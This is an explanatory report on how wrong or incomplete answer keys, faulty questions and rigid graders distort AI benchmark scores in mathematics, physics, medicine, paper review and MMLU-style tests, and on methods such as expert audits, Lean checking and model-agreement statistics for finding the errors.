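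In January 2026 Epoch AI launched a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a collection of problems that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them in its first test. It made some new observations about one problem, but the problem's author had expected such observations and found them relatively uninteresting. A program that checks for full solutions can't judge whether observations are interesting. *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that the model later solved one of the problems, and that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed it, confirmed the solution. Three other models then solved it too.

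### Proofs that a computer can check

Most open problems ask whether a statement is true, and the solution to such a problem is a proof. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof can use any method, as long as each step follows from the ones before it.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean as the grader. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. To solve a problem, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Epoch AI has since recorded solutions to 17 of the 68, including any that people found without AI.

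Lean removes the need to read the proof, but somebody still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person translating it into Lean forgets "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A system could disprove it in a few lines. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, and the benchmark would count this as settling one of the oldest problems in number theory.

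A bad translation can therefore do the same harm as a wrong answer key. It can lead the benchmark to credit a trivial result or reject a solution to the problem mathematicians care about. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from Google's Formal Conjectures project. Epoch AI had AI systems translate the other 18, which are fairly simple and have passed a first review. Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors.

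People still have much less to check than in FrontierMath. A conjecture is usually a few lines long, and checking its translation doesn't require knowing the answer. An unexpectedly short proof is also a good reason to reread the statement.

Problems can also be wrongly listed as open. In 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems listed as open on Bloom's website. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom had not seen a solution. The list of solved problems was an incomplete key, and GPT-5's answers were correct results missing from it. They were useful but not new mathematics, and a check in Lean could not have distinguished them from new solutions.

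Epoch AI reports that, as of 29 October 2026, no model it had evaluated on the benchmark had a stated knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. All the recorded solutions were published after that, so the models can't have learned them in training. They could still have learned an older solution that everyone has overlooked.

### When experts expect the wrong answer

For a problem with no answer key, a benchmark maker could also use the answer that most experts expect. Grading against that answer would have rejected two results that OpenAI's models produced in autumn 2026.

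The first concerns multiplying whole numbers. The method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method would take about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had published an AI-generated algorithm on 6 October that needs very slightly fewer steps. In a note on the algorithm, Harvey wrote that researchers had widely believed n log n to be the limit.

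The second concerns matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. Over several decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. On 24 November, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows would then take a billion operations, compared with 100 million if the exponent were 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better, and Lean has checked the exponent.

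Whole numbers are slightly easier to multiply than experts had thought, and matrices are harder than many had hoped. If a benchmark had asked for the matrix exponent in the summer of 2026, an expert might well have entered 2, and other experts might have approved it. The benchmark would then have given the point to a system that guessed 2 and not to one that proved 9/4. Reviewers who share the question writer's expectation can't correct this kind of error, but a proof can if the benchmark grades it.

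### Marking proofs by hand

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and someone has to read them to decide whether they are valid. To make marking consistent, examiners often use a scheme that awards points for particular steps, usually taken from the official solution. A valid proof that uses a different method may contain none of those steps.

Suppose students have to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The official solution uses induction, which shows that the formula holds for 1 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The marking scheme gives one mark for the first case, one for stating the assumption and two for the step to the next number. A student can instead write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). A marker who followed the scheme strictly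 would give this complete proof no marks, but would give two out of four to a student who began the induction and got stuck on the step to the next number.

A mathematician would notice the problem at once in a proof this short. It is harder to notice in a ten-page argument that uses unfamiliar methods, and a language model marking the proof may stick to the marking scheme it was given. We don't have a good count of how often AI systems lose marks this way.

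AI systems sometimes solve problems in ways that the problem's author didn't foresee. The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in March 2026 included one that no earlier model had solved. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so the model got its point. Under a marking scheme based on the author's own solution, it could have lost most of the marks.

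In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave several AI systems ten problems, from a broad range of fields, that had come up in the contributors' own research. The contributors had solutions, and referees judged the AI systems' proofs in written reports. Abouzaid and Srivastava published the human solutions, the AI solutions and the reports together, so other mathematicians can check whether a referee rejected an argument because it was wrong or because it was unfamiliar.

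Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems basically right. A script that compares numbers would have returned a single total, but readers of a proof have to decide whether a gap is a detail that any specialist could fill in or a missing part of the argument. With only ten problems, one decision changes the score by ten percentage points.

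## Science benchmarks re-marked by experts

A FrontierMath answer is usually a number that a script can compare with the key. In physics the answer is often a formula that can be written in many ways, and questions can also depend on conventions that the author took for granted. In September 2026, a team led by Yale University published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit of six physics benchmarks. The team wanted to know why models scored badly on these tests when physicists were reporting good results from using the same models in their research.

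### Who checked the physics questions

PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist of exercises and exam-style problems. Experts wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, which deals with materials such as solids and liquids. CritPt contains research-level challenges from most areas of physics. The audit left out questions with pictures.

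For HLE-Physics and the three sets of exercises, the team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and gave physics PhD students the 250 questions it failed. The audit covered only these failures, so wrong keys that the model had matched stayed in the tests. The students saw the question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review, then decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. A "benchmark error" could be a wrong reference answer or a faulty question, such as one that left out a necessary assumption.

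Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of these, both students thought the model's answer was acceptable and differed only on whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22, or 11% of the questions with two reviews, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every selected question, including those the model had answered correctly. They outlined their own approach before reading any reference solution, then checked the answer and repaired the question if possible. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. Each question had only one reviewer, so we don't know how often a second specialist would have disagreed.

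The table shows what the reviewers found and how GPT-5.6-Sol's score changed. Each score is an average over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five.

| Benchmark | Questions | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
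| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

Of the 308 errors in total, 63% came from the benchmarks, 31% from the graders and 6% from the model.

### A right answer that scored zero

One PHYBench question is to find the tension T in a rope around three identical balls, each of weight P, that touch one another on a smooth surface. The rope is at the height of the balls' centres, and a fourth identical ball rests on top.

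The top ball presses down on each lower ball with a force of P/3. Because of the angle at which the balls touch, it also pushes each one outwards with a force of P/(3√2). The two stretches of rope that meet at a ball are 60 degrees apart, and together they pull it inwards with a force of √3 × T. Setting the outward and inward forces equal gives T = P/(3√6), which was the model's answer. The key has √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 shows that they are the same:

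P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

Both are about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader measures how much one written formula would have to change to become the other, and it scored the model's answer zero.

The graders made similar mistakes on PRISM-Physics. In a question about a diver slowing down underwater, the model wrote the equation of motion in terms of speed, while the key had it in terms of position. All the results agreed, but the program rejected the answer.

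These errors also affected the comparison between models. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led with 46.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. After the audit, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6-Sol slightly ahead. The original gaps may have reflected how each model wrote its formulas more than how well it understood the physics. Part of the rise comes from the team's decision to count an answer as right only if it got full marks, although PHYBench can also give partial credit.

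Some of the wrong keys were easy to spot. An HLE-Physics question asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars as an observer sees them. The key gives −√2, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so the fraction cannot be negative. The reference solution had the right algebra but an arithmetic mistake in the last line, and the correct value is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and lists three possible times, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The model replied that the time could not be determined from the information given, while the key had 33 nanoseconds.

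### What the corrected physics scores measure

The three expert-written tests all show large gains, but for different reasons. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% (about 95 right answers out of 202) to 78.7% (about 91 out of 116). The number of right answers hardly changed, and the increase came from the team removing 86 faulty questions instead of repairing them. GPT-5.6-Sol's failures determined which questions the students reviewed, which could have favoured it, but Fable 5's score rose almost as much, from 47.0% to 75.7%.

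CMT-Benchmark offers the cleanest comparison because the team used the same grader before and after the corrections. The specialists found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from the equivalent of 30.5 right answers out of 50 to about 43 out of 49.

For CritPt, the original 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That score covers all 70 challenges, but the Yale-led team had specialists for only 56 of them. The official solutions aren't public, so the specialists worked out their own. Graded against these solutions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the questions as originally worded. Repairing 19 questions and removing two raised this to 87.5%.

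The choice of 56 challenges explains little of the jump. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges means fewer than 23 right answers. Even if all of those were among the 56, the model would have scored only 40% on that set. The other 42 percentage points or more must come from differences in how the model ran, what the reference answers were, or how the grader compared the model's answers with them.

The audit attributes most of the gap to differences in evaluation, citing the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. This is plausible, but wrong official answers could also cause such a gap. Artificial Analysis publishes only a total score, so outsiders can't check which answers it rejected or why.

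Most of the repairs were small. In CritPt's challenge 44, the task is to find the lowest energy of a honeycomb-shaped arrangement of interacting spins, but the original wording didn't specify which of physicists' two conventions to use for the value of a spin. One convention gives every spin half the value it has in the other. The energy depends on products of two spins, so the two answers differ by a factor of four. The specialist added the formula for the energy, which settles the convention without making the calculation easier.

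Anthropic has also had experts correct CritPt. According to the Yale-led audit, the experts changed 31 problem statements, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. The model, corrections and grader all differed from the audit's, but the result supports the view that the original scores were far too low.

The corrected version also separates weaker models from stronger ones more clearly, because faulty questions and graders had lowered the best models' scores the most. On CritPt, the mid-sized open model Qwen3.8-27B rose from 5.4% to 28.2%, but GPT-5.6-Sol gained more, and its lead over Qwen grew from 27 points to 59.

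GPT-5.6-Sol still made real mistakes. On one particle physics question, it correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model added their reciprocals and answered 35/384. The researchers also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and couldn't get a full solution to any of them, so a score near 90% on well-posed questions doesn't mean that a model can do a physicist's job.

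### When the experts' own solutions were wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from current physics research. Specialists in different areas contributed them, often by changing the conditions of a problem they had solved in a recent paper. A world expert could do a typical calculation in about a day or less.

The researchers avoided comparing formulas by asking for numbers. One contributor's question was about the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The researchers added the material's properties and asked for the rate at two axion masses. An agent could write its formula in any form, as long as it arrived at the right two numbers.

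This made grading easier but didn't guarantee that the contributors' numbers were right. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several problems that it had solved. The organisers rechecked these cases and took them back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answers in every case. Because there were only 50 problems, each correction raised Astra's score by two percentage points.

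After the final runs, the organisers also found, through an automated analysis of the answers, that two problems hadn't fully specified their conventions. They widened the key to accept the conventions that the agents had used. A new agent may therefore use another reasonable convention that the key doesn't yet allow.

Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the open models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. Each agent ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46.

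No agent solved the remaining problem, which is to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution bends the meaning of some terms in the question, but they kept the question because researchers sometimes have to work with imprecise information. Reviewers applying the stricter standard of the Yale-led audit might well have called it faulty.

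Disagreement with Astra was a reason for experts to recheck their solutions, but an answer counted as wrong only if they found the mistake in their own work. This requirement matters because an agent can disagree with a correct answer. For example, one problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Two weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, but the expert's answer was right.

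### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, 11% of them in biology and medicine and 7% in chemistry. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, used people and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It found that the answers to about 29% of them were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

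The way the makers built the test made such errors more likely. They accepted a question with a short written answer only if every AI model they tried got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. As with ImageNet's hardest pictures, this selection keeps questions whose keys are wrong. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which left about 13,000 questions for people to review. The questions were so specialised that the makers didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution.

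The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors made the test. They reply to FutureHouse in their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They had recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They then removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the students had found, and repeated the process with another 200. The organisers, students and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. From this, the makers estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole test.

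The benchmark's makers put the rate at about 18% for a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, which they argue explains most of the difference from FutureHouse's figure. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. The makers add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

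These are fair reasons not to count every objection as an error. But if only the contributor's unpublished experience supports an answer, other experts can't tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong. Even an 18% rate matters, because if all of those keys were wrong and a system never matched them, it could score at most 82%.

#### A corrected version

The makers of HLE have promised an updated version, HLE-Rolling, that will take account of such feedback. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the Chinese company Alibaba, have already revised the original test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable.

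Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. The researchers revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision could be limited to the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, so the nearly three-quarters of questions that didn't pass unchanged did not necessarily all have wrong answers.

The change in scores gives a better idea of how many questions matter. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole 10-point gain came from the 38-point gain on the changed questions, those questions made up about 26% of the test. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also imply 26%.

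Among the answers that needed revision, incorrect answers made up 97% of the faults in biology and medicine and about 70% in chemistry, where notation problems were more common. One chemistry question described a complex of three protein molecules and three lipids, but the masses it gave didn't add up, so no answer could satisfy it. With corrected masses, the lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin.

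Some corrections are more debatable. In one method for speeding up language models, a small "draft" model proposes words and the main model accepts or rejects them. One question was how often the main model accepts a proposal if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer chips can round the two calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which the theory predicts. Whether the old answer was an error depends on whether the question was about the theory or about real computers.

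Using models to help correct an answer key also risks moving it towards those models' answers. Alibaba makes two of the eight tested models, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, which was about average, so its result shows no obvious sign of favouritism.

The estimates for HLE are hard to reconcile. The Yale-led team found benchmark errors in 86 of 202 physics questions, or 43%, even though it checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Physics may have more errors than other subjects, but the standards also differ. The physicists rejected a question if it left out a necessary assumption, whereas HLE's makers gave the question's author a chance to defend it.

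### Clinicians' notes that leave things out

Many scientific and medical tasks don't end in a single answer. AI scribes, for example, write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers usually test them by comparing each note with one a clinician wrote for the same conversation.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 53 such reference notes from a collection called PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench with transcripts of the conversations. Their instructions allowed valid paraphrases. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

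Fox and colleagues rated about a third of the discrepancies in PriMock57 as critical. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones. Others were plain errors or cases in which the note was too certain. In one conversation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

If an AI scribe correctly records an allergy that the clinician left out, a comparison with the clinician's note counts the allergy as an unsupported addition. If the scribe leaves it out too, nobody notices, so the comparison rewards a system for repeating the clinician's omissions.

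However, Fox and colleagues point out that a discrepancy is not always a mistake, because a concise note can legitimately leave out parts of the conversation. It's also hard to agree on which facts matter. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, they agreed barely more often than chance. Written criteria improved agreement considerably, and two clinicians who later applied them never differed from the existing grades by more than one level.

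Fox and colleagues built a new key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts in each conversation, other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinician's note. They tested the method on conversations whose facts people had already written down, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts. However, 17 of the 98 repaired notes failed the strictest check. A list made from the transcript can also contain more than a good clinician would write down, so a system could lose marks for being sensibly brief.

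### Planted errors and the errors already there

AI systems can also check scientific papers for mistakes. Since nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in real papers, researchers usually plant some. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) does this with CRED, a benchmark for papers that evaluate government policies. The paper classifies the errors that such papers can contain, then measures how many known errors of these types a system finds.

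Recall has risen quickly. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% when each paper had one error. Recall is lower when a paper has several.

With recall at 99%, the main question is whether a system's extra findings are false alarms or real mistakes by the paper's author. To measure precision, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott asked an expert to judge findings, but those findings came from an older model, Codex 5.5, not the system with 99% recall.

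Other benchmarks handle extra findings differently. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) plants 100 errors in ten psychology papers and doesn't measure false positives. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has the AI review each paper four times, once without planted errors and three times with four errors each. It uses the reviews of the unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

But unaltered papers can contain mistakes too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong calculations and contradictions. Experts checked 316 of the mistakes GPT-5 reported and found that most were real.

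*FLAWS* (2025) limits the number of findings instead. A system gets credit if the planted error is among its first three findings, or its first ten in an easier version. This discourages long lists of guesses, but the score still depends on the answer key. If a paper has three serious mistakes besides the planted one and the system lists those first, it fails the three-finding test.

The planted errors can be faulty too. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers used a program to insert mistakes into papers, then checked 40 of the mistakes by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors at all. A reviewer that reported all 33 valid errors and nothing else would have a recall of 82.5% on these 40, despite missing nothing that was clearly wrong.

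### Papers and protein functions that nobody had listed

A systematic review tries to find every study that meets certain criteria, such as every trial of a particular drug. Researchers often test AI systems on this task by using the list of studies in a published review as the answer key. But the original reviewers may have overlooked some eligible studies.

Checking a system's extra findings can reveal correct results that are missing from the answer key. In 2025, Christian Cao and colleagues used a system called otto-SR to repeat 12 reviews by Cochrane, which is known for its careful methods. The system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. Anyone can settle whether a study was eligible by reading it and comparing it with the review's criteria.

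Experts checking a prediction about a protein may find that no evidence has been published yet. Biologists record the known functions of proteins in public databases, but they have tested most proteins for only a few functions, if any. If a program predicts a function that the database doesn't list, the prediction may be false, or nobody may have done the experiment.

In 2009, Curtis Huttenhower and colleagues ran experiments to test one group of predictions of which yeast proteins help to build mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The prediction methods performed better than their scores against the existing database had suggested. Gaps in the database had also lowered some methods' scores more than others', so comparisons between the methods were misleading.

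In CAFA, the field's main contest, the organisers collect predictions, wait several months for laboratories to publish new results, and then score the predictions against those results. Teams can therefore get credit for predicting functions that no database listed at the time. But biologists choose their experiments for their own reasons, and a correct prediction still counts as false if nobody tests it before the deadline.

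## Using the models' own answers to find errors in the key

Having experts recheck a whole benchmark is slow, and on many tests they would spend most of that time on questions with nothing wrong. Evaluators can instead take the answers they already have from running several models on the test, and ask people to check only the questions on which the models agree with one another but not with the key. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath also used AI to flag problems before people checked them.

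### Choosing which questions to check

A question that every model gets wrong may just be hard, but an error in the key is more likely if they all give the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 missed the same 160 of its more than 12,000 questions. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 models picked the same "wrong" option. In six of those seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such close agreement is rare, though, and the key is usually right even when every model misses the question.

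On a small test, people can check every suspicious question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses four statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions in total. The researchers checked the original exam materials for each question that no more than one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on a picture, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

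The method also works for incomplete keys. In the Dutch puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), one word has to fit three clues. The researchers checked every unlisted answer that came up at least six times across their experiments, added the valid ones to the key, and rescored all the runs. This check could still miss a valid answer that only one model thought of, although the researchers found four of these by reading all the rejected answers from a few models.

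### Twelve models against the MMLU key

MMLU is a good place to test the method because people have already rechecked part of its key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that annotators reviewed by hand, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, including 33% with a wrong key and 14% that were unclear.

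On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study of 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found that another 29 were wrong and couldn't settle the other six.

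The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a third option. Even if the six unresolved keys are all correct, 91% of the flagged keys were wrong.

One question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The answer in the key was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because GDP measures what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumer spending and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so GDP doesn't change.

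But requiring all 12 models to reject a key missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously rejected only 34 of the original keys, or 40%. A single model that disagrees with the others keeps a question off the list. If each model independently had a 93% chance of correctly answering a question with a wrong key, all 12 would do so only 42% of the time. A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author or by having memorised the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests memorisation as a possible reason why models score points on faulty questions.

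The 40% also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong keys remain. If unanimous answers also reveal 40% of the previously unknown errors, the 63 found this way imply about 158 wrong keys in the 5,406 questions, or 2.9%. The real number is probably higher, since expert reviewers and models are both most likely to notice the obvious mistakes.

### Comparing strong and weak models

A less strict method is to check which models disagree with the key. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones when it is correct, and less often when it is wrong.

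Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, puts this into a formula. It gives each model an ability θ and describes each question with four numbers. The chance that a model matches the key is:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a match is close to c for very weak models and close to d for very strong ones. On a sound question with four options, c is about 0.25, because a weak model can guess, and d is close to 1. With a wrong key, d can fall to 0. The table shows the result for a = 2 and b = 0:

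| Model's ability θ | Match with a correct key (d = 1) | Match with a wrong key (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 26% | 25% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 13% |
| 2 (strong) | 99% | 0.4% |

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this to look for wrong keys in seven benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models and estimated each model's ability from the questions on which stronger models tended to do better. They then fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the question if the curve with d = 0 fit the models' answers better.

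The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving out the subjective ones, 95% had a wrong label. The method found about 710 faulty questions and missed roughly 550, so it found a little over half of them.

Much of the benefit comes from giving more weight to strong models. When Land and Bikel ranked questions by how often the ten strongest models rejected the key, the key was wrong for 91.5% of the top 200, compared with 73.5% when they counted all models equally. A benchmark maker could therefore get most of the full method's benefit without the statistics by checking which answers the ten best models reject. The full method also needs many models to work well. Among its top 100 flags, 98% were right with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

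These percentages depend on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, because 20,000 questions were too many to review by hand. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label and decided which side was right. It was also one of the 114 models, but removing its answers hardly changed the ranking. A mistake that most strong models share could still affect both the flags and the verdicts. When Land and Bikel read the top flags themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes upheld a label when the choice was a matter of taste.

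They also manually checked 27 questions that the formula couldn't handle because no ordinary language model's answer matched the key. They judged 22 of the labels to be wrong and the other five to be subjective.

#### How the wrong labels got there

Some of the errors came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key has 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. A multiple-choice version of the test kept 150 as the key and didn't offer 240 as an option.

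Another problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path before it hits the ground. The original textbook problem had the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned it into a ten-option question and marked 198.7 as correct, although 209.1 was also an option. JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, inherited the mistake. It counts a response of 198.7 metres as better than one of 202.7, although both are wrong.

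Other wrong labels came from the rules used to create them. RM-Bench pairs a good response with one that contains a deliberate error. Its hard version tests whether a model prefers style over substance by making the good response very short and the faulty one long and well formatted. But the short version sometimes leaves out everything the user wanted. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The "good" response restates the task in one sentence, while the "bad" one has working code. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the fitted questions in the hard chat section.

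#### A model that agrees with the wrong labels

Once researchers know which labels are wrong, they can look for models that agree with those labels unusually often. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers train to grade other models' outputs. On tests of picking the best response, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers.

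A model is unlikely to match wrong labels by judging the responses well. Skywork's developers trained their model on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may have included test questions or very similar ones. They may also have tuned it too closely to this type of benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data for this version isn't public. On the factual tests, the reward models didn't match wrong labels more often than other models.

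### When models share a mistake

Models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence against the key than it would be if their errors were independent. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the match fell to 26% or 27%.

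On 134 of the MMStar questions, or 8.9%, every model whose answer the program could read chose the same option, and that option differed from the key's. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions "candidates" and leave human reviewers to decide whether the key is wrong. An earlier version of their program counted only 12 such questions because it had filled in the key's answers where the models' answers should have been.

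*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger effect. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Errors in the answer keys may cause part of this. All these studies count an answer as wrong if it differs from the key, so two models that both answer correctly when the key is wrong appear to share an error. This should happen more often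 with accurate models, because they make fewer real mistakes.

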